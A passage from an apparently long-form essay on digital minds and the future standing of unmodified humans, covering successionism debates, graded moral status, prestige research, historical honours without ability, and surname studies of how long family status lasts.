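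The survey defined super-beneficiaries as digital minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity. Most respondents doubted that such minds would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind, so their forecasts of rapid growth depend mainly on large numbers of more ordinary minds. This offers little reassurance to humans competing for resources, because in the example a million copies reduced the human's share far more than a high k did.

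Many respondents came from research groups and networks concerned with digital minds, so according to the survey's report, they probably overrepresent people who think the subject is important. Ten years is also very short compared with the thousands of years considered here, and a kind of mind that is rare in its first decade could be common a thousand years later.

### Successionism and its critics

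Some people are willing to let digital minds take over if those minds can matter as much as humans and be far more numerous. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Scott Alexander discusses the quarrel in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). He also quotes a website of the effective accelerationists, a movement that wants faster technological progress: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure."

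Speciesism usually means giving a being's interests less weight just because of its species. Page's charge of speciesism would be fair against someone who thought a conscious machine's pain mattered less because it was a machine's. But people can object to being killed without being speciesists. Alexander bets that even Page would want humans to fight back if a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens were coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He argues that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, because people have rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by minds that didn't use force.

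He would also need the successors to be conscious, and he would be happier if they were distinct individuals with some interest in art and philosophy. He doesn't expect AI systems to turn out this way by default. He also doesn't expect people to keep up by merging with machines. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing.

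In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan published Hanson's ratings of three futures on a scale from 0 (the worst case) to 10 (the best).

| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without AI until they die out naturally | 2 |
| The age of emulations arrives | 5 |
| The age of emulations arrives and biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan was appalled, and wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that an infinite population of emulations could not make up for it. Hanson answered that a drop from 5 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. He also accused Caplan of believing that only creatures made of particular atoms can matter.

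Hanson's answer is consistent, but his ratings imply a trade that few people would accept. Suppose one choice guarantees the age of emulations but kills all biological humans a year later (rated 4.9). Another gives a 96 percent chance of emulations with humans still alive (rated 5) and a 4 percent chance that humans carry on without AI (rated 2). The second choice scores 0.96 × 5 + 0.04 × 2 = 4.88, slightly less than the first. Taken literally, the ratings imply that losing every biological human is better than a 4 percent risk of a future without AI.

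Much of the disagreement is about consciousness. One of Caplan's readers found Hanson's ratings reasonable if emulations have experiences. If they don't, nobody in the third future has experiences after the first year. Respondents to the 2025 survey considered brain simulations the type of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, which gives Hanson's view some support.

Another reader imagined everyone waking up as software, with unchanged minds and cheap robot bodies, and asked how terrible that would be. Someone who doesn't find it terrible presumably cares more about particular people and their memories than about biological bodies. But in Hanson's scenario only about 1,000 people need to be scanned, so if biological humans died out, almost everyone now alive would be dead rather than living as software.

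Objections to force don't apply if the last holdouts decide not to have unmodified children. The last traditional native speaker of Manx, Ned Maddrell, died in 1974. The language had declined largely because parents thought English would be more useful to their children. Enthusiasts have since revived it, generally without thinking it superior to English. People could likewise want unmodified humans to continue without thinking that humans matter more than other minds.

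### What the amoeba comparison would need

An amoeba almost certainly feels nothing, so people usually assume it has no moral status. Humans would have the same status only if their interests counted for nothing. Living alongside more capable minds can't cause that, because a burn would still hurt a human just as much.

A graded view could support something nearly as bad. Suppose a human's interests have a weight of 1 and a posthuman's have a weight of 1,000,000. If a human's remaining life contains 100 units of welfare and a posthuman's snack gives it 0.001 units, then

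human life = 100 × 1 = 100

posthuman snack = 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

The posthuman could kill the human for the snack and claim to have done the right thing. To reach that conclusion, one has to assume all of the following:

- Moral status depends on how capable a mind is, and the ability to feel or to answer for one's actions is not enough for full status.
- It keeps rising above the human level, so there is no strong threshold.
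- It rises so steeply that trivial wants can outweigh human lives.
- No right to life stands in the way of adding up weighted interests like this.

The amoeba comparison describes only a vast gap in capability, which doesn't establish any of these assumptions. Humans also have abilities that amoebas lack, such as asking for reasons and making promises, and Buchanan bases equal status on these abilities.

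Future minds could still believe that humans matter very little. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, discusses the philosopher Joseph Vukov's definition of personhood, under which a being is a person if it belongs to a natural kind whose normal members have some advanced cognitive capacity. A human with severe brain damage therefore still counts as a person, and a sufficiently sophisticated robot could too. But humans decided which capacities are "advanced". Porter sees no reason in principle why posthumans would call humans persons if the gap between them were as large as the one between humans and beetles. On a strong threshold view, posthumans would be making a moral mistake, but humans could lose their rights anyway.

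## Respect, rank and prestige among unequal minds

Future minds that accepted humans as moral equals and let them keep all their rights might still not admire them. How likely that is depends on why people respect each other.

### Dominance and prestige

*The evolution of prestige* (2001), by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, distinguishes two routes to high rank, dominance and prestige. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, describes dominance as the part of social hierarchy that comes from aggression, threats and intimidation. Prestige comes from valued skill or knowledge. A bully gets the best seat by the fire because others fear him, while a great hunter gets it because younger hunters want to sit near her and learn.

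Henrich and Gil-White explain prestige as a kind of payment:

1. People learn most of what they know from others, so it pays to copy someone who is good at it.
2. Watching from a distance teaches little, so learners need to spend time near the person they copy.
3. To earn that time, they offer deference, such as praise, favours and gifts.
4. Newcomers who can't yet judge skill look at whom everyone else defers to, and start there.

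A weaker group can't keep dominance because nobody fears its threats. Prestige doesn't require winning a fight, but if this account is right, learners stop deferring to people once they have nothing left to learn from them. A mind that surpassed humans at everything would have no reason to flatter a human surgeon. The fourth step might keep some respect alive for a while, because newcomers would copy the deference they saw, but they would eventually notice that it brought them no benefit.

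People earn prestige through knowledge, but also by getting a group to cooperate and by contributing to shared projects, as Cheng mentions in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, a study of rural Colombia, say more generally that prestige typically tracks the ability to benefit others. So humans could keep some prestige if they had anything to offer that the newer minds valued. From the late twelfth century, for example, many Italian cities hired their chief magistrate from another city because an outsider had no part in the local feuds. He didn't have to be cleverer than the locals. Humans might play a similar role for rival clans of emulations, though an emulation from a third clan could do the job much faster.

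### Rank among one's own kind

People mostly compare themselves with those near them, whom sociologists call their *reference group*. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1930 that beggars envy more successful beggars, not millionaires. If he was right, humans who had each other's respect might not care much that distant minds outranked them.

Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2011), in *The Local Ladder Effect*, compared how well wealth and local respect predict well-being, which they measured by combining life satisfaction with the balance of good and bad feelings.

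| People | Measure of respect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 members of 12 student groups | Ratings by fellow members and by themselves, plus leadership posts held | Respect predicted well-being (coefficient 0.35), but family income did not (0.02) |
| 315 Americans online | Own ratings in their three most important groups | 0.43 for respect, 0.07 for income and education |
| 228 people online | None; researchers asked them to compare themselves with people at the top or bottom of a ladder | Comparing themselves with people nobody respected left them happier than comparing themselves with the most respected; a ladder of wealth, education and jobs made no difference |
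| 116 business students, before and nine months after graduation | Own ratings among classmates, then usually at work | Those who gained respect became happier (0.22) |

In the student groups, members who were one standard deviation higher in respect were about a third of a standard deviation happier. The second and fourth studies are weaker evidence because the same people reported both their respect and their mood, and cheerful people may simply assume that others admire them. The first study partly avoids this problem by using other members' ratings of respect. The third is an experiment, though it measured only how people felt just afterwards. The samples were fairly small, but all four studies linked greater respect to feeling happier.

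Humans who respected each other would still have a kind of prestige, but the amoeba comparison is about what the newer minds think of humans, and local respect doesn't affect that. The people of North Sentinel Island presumably admire their best fishers, but officials in Delhi don't ask those fishers for advice. Anderson and colleagues found that respect makes people happy partly by giving them a sense of power and acceptance. A village elder can have both even if the villagers make no important decisions. So humans could keep much of what makes rank enjoyable after losing their rank in the wider world.

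Humans would need some distance from posthumans even to keep ranking themselves against each other. In the experiment, a few sentences of instruction were enough to change whom people compared themselves with. A human who worked for posthumans, or whose sister had become an emulation, would have such minds in her reference group every day. Holdouts who lived apart, as the Amish do, would find it easier to keep comparing themselves with each other.

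### What humans would compete over

Caplan complained that Hanson wrote almost nothing about the lives of biological humans in his book about emulations. In their exchange on Econlib, Hanson replied that very little happens to biological humans in that period, so giving them equal space would have made the book very short. Caplan called this bizarre, since on Hanson's own account humans become rich people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and how their status games would change.

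Caplan has a point, because jobs supply much of people's rank today. Most of the business students went from being ranked among classmates to being ranked among coworkers. Humans without jobs would have to compete for rank in some other way, perhaps through sport, religion, gardening or the number of their grandchildren.

What unmodified humans chose to admire could affect whether they survived. A community that admired large families would have a good chance of replacing the children who left to be enhanced. If it admired the newest brain implant instead, it would soon run short of unmodified members, and the most ambitious young people would probably leave first.

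### Speed, servants and nostalgia

In Hanson's society of emulations, speed is a mark of high status. He told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that running a mind twice as fast would cost about twice as much. The cheapest emulations might run at a thousandth of human speed, and others costing a billion times as much might run at a million times human speed. Faster emulations would be wealthier, and cultures at different speeds would diverge, so society would stratify by speed.

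In Hanson's scenario, a typical emulated office worker would run about 1,000 times faster than a human. An emulation running at human speed would need only a thousandth of the worker's hardware, so running that slowly would suggest it was poor or retired. In his talk on uploading, Hanson says that fast emulations win arguments. He compares slow ones to the ghosts of literature, whom one can talk to for a price, but with little point because they can't influence much. Biological humans couldn't speed up, so they would remain at a speed that emulations associated with poverty, retirement and lack of influence.

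Human servants would also be expensive for what they did, and some rich emulations might like that. According to io9, Hanson predicts that human servants could become status symbols, although the article doesn't quote him on it. Male servants were also status symbols in Britain, which taxed them as a luxury from 1777 to 1937. A footman in uniform showed visitors that his employer could afford him. But the prestige went to the employer, and a human footman in an emulation's household would probably get no more of it than a British footman did.

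Hanson expects emulations to feel perhaps nostalgia and gratitude toward humans, but not much respect. He compares this to how people now think of their ancestors. Most of the emulations would be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, which makes the lack of respect easier to understand. Gratitude might help keep humans alive, but emulations could be grateful to humans without deferring to them.

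### Respect that doesn't depend on ability

People do honour others who are no more able than themselves, sometimes for centuries. Descent is the most common reason. In 1055 a Chinese emperor made the head of Confucius's family a duke, about 1,500 years after Confucius died. The family kept the title for 880 years, through conquests by the Mongols and the Manchus. China's officials had all studied Confucius's teachings, and a foreign ruler who honoured his descendants looked more like a proper emperor, so the title survived even though nobody supposed that each duke was as wise as Confucius. The honours ended when later governments no longer needed that support. The Nationalists replaced the dukedom with a civil post in 1935, and in 1966 Red Guards dug up graves in the family cemetery.

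In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville argued that French peasants had once put up with the nobles' privileges because the nobles governed their districts, kept order and helped the poor. By the eighteenth century royal officials did most of this work, but the nobles still collected dues and escaped some of the heaviest taxes. Tocqueville thought this made peasants hate them more than when they had been powerful. He found less hatred in much of Germany, where lords still governed and many peasants were still serfs. In August 1789 France's National Assembly voted to abolish feudal privileges, and it abolished hereditary nobility the following year. Bad harvests and a bankrupt government were also major causes of the revolution. Even so, reserved seats in parliament or a tax paid to humans could cause similar resentment if the newer minds could no longer see what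 humans did to deserve them.

Humans would also have a claim to respect because humans created the newer minds. The closest historical parallel may be the Greeks under Roman rule. Romans learned philosophy, medicine and much of their literature from the Greeks, and young men from good families, including Cicero, went to Athens to study. When the Roman general Sulla captured Athens in 86 BC, his soldiers killed a great many people before he called them off. According to Plutarch, he said he was sparing the living for the sake of the dead. Romans often admired the dead Greeks and looked down on the living ones, and the poet Juvenal mocked Greeks who came to Rome to flatter the rich. Athens stayed a centre of learning until the emperor Justinian, a Christian, banned the teaching of philosophy there in 529. Like Juvenal's Greeks, the humans of the year 5000 would not have done the admired work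 themselves, and would have to hope that admiration for the people who built the newer minds extended to their distant relatives.

Rarity can make an ordinary person famous. Harry Patch was one of millions of British soldiers in the First World War. By the time he died in 2009, aged 111, he was the last known survivor of the trenches and had received an honorary degree and a French medal. Ishi, the last of the Yahi people of California, gained less from being rare. After he came out of hiding in 1911, he lived in a university museum in San Francisco, where crowds watched him make arrowheads. When he died of tuberculosis in 1916, doctors removed his brain, although a friend at the museum had objected, and it was not reunited with his other remains until 2000. People cared about the war Patch had fought in, but the museum's visitors were merely curious about Ishi. Eight billion humans would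 be too many to gain status from rarity. If only 700 were left, they might be celebrities, but the population would be close to dying out.

Tradition can protect a group's status for centuries, but an appeal to tradition has little force with people who no longer share it. The Vestal Virgins, priestesses who kept a sacred fire burning in Rome for about 1,000 years, had some of the best seats at the games, and a condemned man who met one by chance on his way to execution went free. In 382 the Christian emperor Gratian stopped their public funding. Two years later the senator Symmachus asked for it back, arguing that the old rites had served Rome well. The court refused, and the order closed about ten years after that.

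A ceremonial office can last longer if powerful people find it useful. For most of the time between 1192 and 1868, military rulers called shoguns governed Japan. They could have removed the emperor, but they took their title from him, so they kept him on the throne. Even so, an emperor who succeeded in 1500 wasn't enthroned until 1521, because the court couldn't pay for the ceremony. In 1868 the last shogun's opponents governed in the emperor's name. Under the constitution of 1947, the emperor is a symbol of the state with no political power.

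Ceremonial office may be the best model for humans, because a human could do everything it requires. But it would need only a few humans, and there would be other candidates. Hanson told io9 that retired emulations might play key symbolic roles in the rituals of working ones. Retired emulations would also share more memories with the working ones than humans would.

### How long family status lasts

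Famous cases like these tend to be unusual. Economists have followed surnames to try to measure how long ordinary families keep their position.

Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, used a 1427 tax survey of Florence to estimate how well people with each surname were doing. They compared this with the incomes of Florentines who had the same surname in 2011. About 800 surnames matched, covering 52,000 taxpayers. Earnings 10 percent higher among a surname's holders in 1427 were associated with earnings about 0.4 percent higher in 2011. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile in 1427 earn about 5 percent more today than descendants of one at the 10th. For property and other real wealth, the gap is 12 percent.

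These gaps are small, but they are far larger than one would expect. Earnings in Florence today have an elasticity of about 0.46 between parents and children, which means that a parent's 10 percent advantage becomes about 4.6 percent for the child. Over 20 generations that would leave

0.46^20 ≈ 2 parts in 10 million

The measured figure is 0.04, which would require a factor of about 0.85 per generation. Sharing a surname doesn't prove descent, and many old families have left Florence or died out. But when Barone and Mocetti shuffled the surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles gave a link as strong. When they assumed that the missing families had kept no advantage, the figure fell to 0.016, still well above what a factor of 0.46 per generation would leave.

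*Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012* (Clark and Cummins, 2014) counts surnames at Oxford and Cambridge. In the thirteenth century, a group of rare surnames belonging to wealthy landholders was about 30 times as common there as in the general population. It was still slightly over-represented between 1980 and 2009. Clark and Cummins estimate that families kept 83 percent of their advantage or disadvantage in each generation before 1800 and 73 percent afterwards. Comparing parents with children usually gives estimates between 30 and 50 percent. They attribute the difference to luck. A clever child from a successful family may fail an exam, but luck averages out across a large group of people with the same surname.

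Part of this persistence in status may be an illusion, because some newly successful families may have adopted grand-sounding surnames. Some economists also object that unusual surnames measure how fast groups become more alike, not how mobile individuals are. This objection matters less here, since unmodified humans would be a group.

*The inheritance of social status* (Clark, 2023) reports a similar figure from the family trees of 422,374 people in England. The resemblance in status between relatives fell by a factor of 0.79 with each step of kinship. Clark found the same factor from 1600 to 2022 and argued that it fits genetic inheritance combined with people marrying others like themselves. *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* (Benning, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed his data and found serious problems. Families pass on money and schooling as well as genes,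 and the effects of each can't be separated in his data. His figure for fourth cousins' occupations in one period used 17,382 pairs made from only 1,878 people. The reanalysis also found that the resemblance between parents and children generally weakened over time, so mobility had not stayed constant. This criticism of the genetic explanation is convincing, but status could still change slowly for other reasons.

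Even by Clark's figures, little of a family's advantage would last for thousands of years. If families keep 79 percent of their advantage with each 30-year generation, about 9 percent is left after 300 years and 0.04 percent after 1,000. If they keep 83 percent, 0.2 percent is left after 1,000 years.

### Why human families are a poor guide

In all these studies, old families lost their lead because everyone drifted towards the same average. Unmodified humans might instead watch the average move away from them. Suppose a group of humans starts two standard deviations above the average status of its society and keeps 79 percent of that advantage each generation. Suppose also that its abilities fall behind the average by a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, and that status simply adds the two together:

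status after n generations = 2 × 0.79^n − 0.1 × n

| Years | Inherited advantage | Loss from falling behind | Status relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| 150 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 180 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 3.3 | −3.3 |

The group drops below average in under 200 years, even at the slow rate of a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. Even embryo selection could move a population's average score about ten times as fast. Emulations and artificial minds might improve much faster than that.

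Poor families in England drifted up towards the average, just as rich ones drifted down. Their children could go to the same schools as other children and marry into other families. Unmodified humans could not catch up with more advanced minds in this way without modifying themselves, and they could not have children with software.

Wealth might last longer than other kinds of status, because owning things takes less ability than practising law. Clark found that 84 to 86 percent of differences in wealth persisted from one generation to the next, more than for occupation or education, and the Florentine gap was also larger for wealth. *Social Mobility and Political Regimes*, a study of Hungary from 1949 to 2017, argues that high-status families pass on a general advantage, which their children can use to become doctors, engineers or politicians. That works as long as the children can do those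 jobs. Oxford's entrance exams included a Latin test until 1940, and the descendants of medieval landholders could learn Latin as well as anyone. But family connections would not help an unmodified child pass an exam that posthumans had written for their own children.
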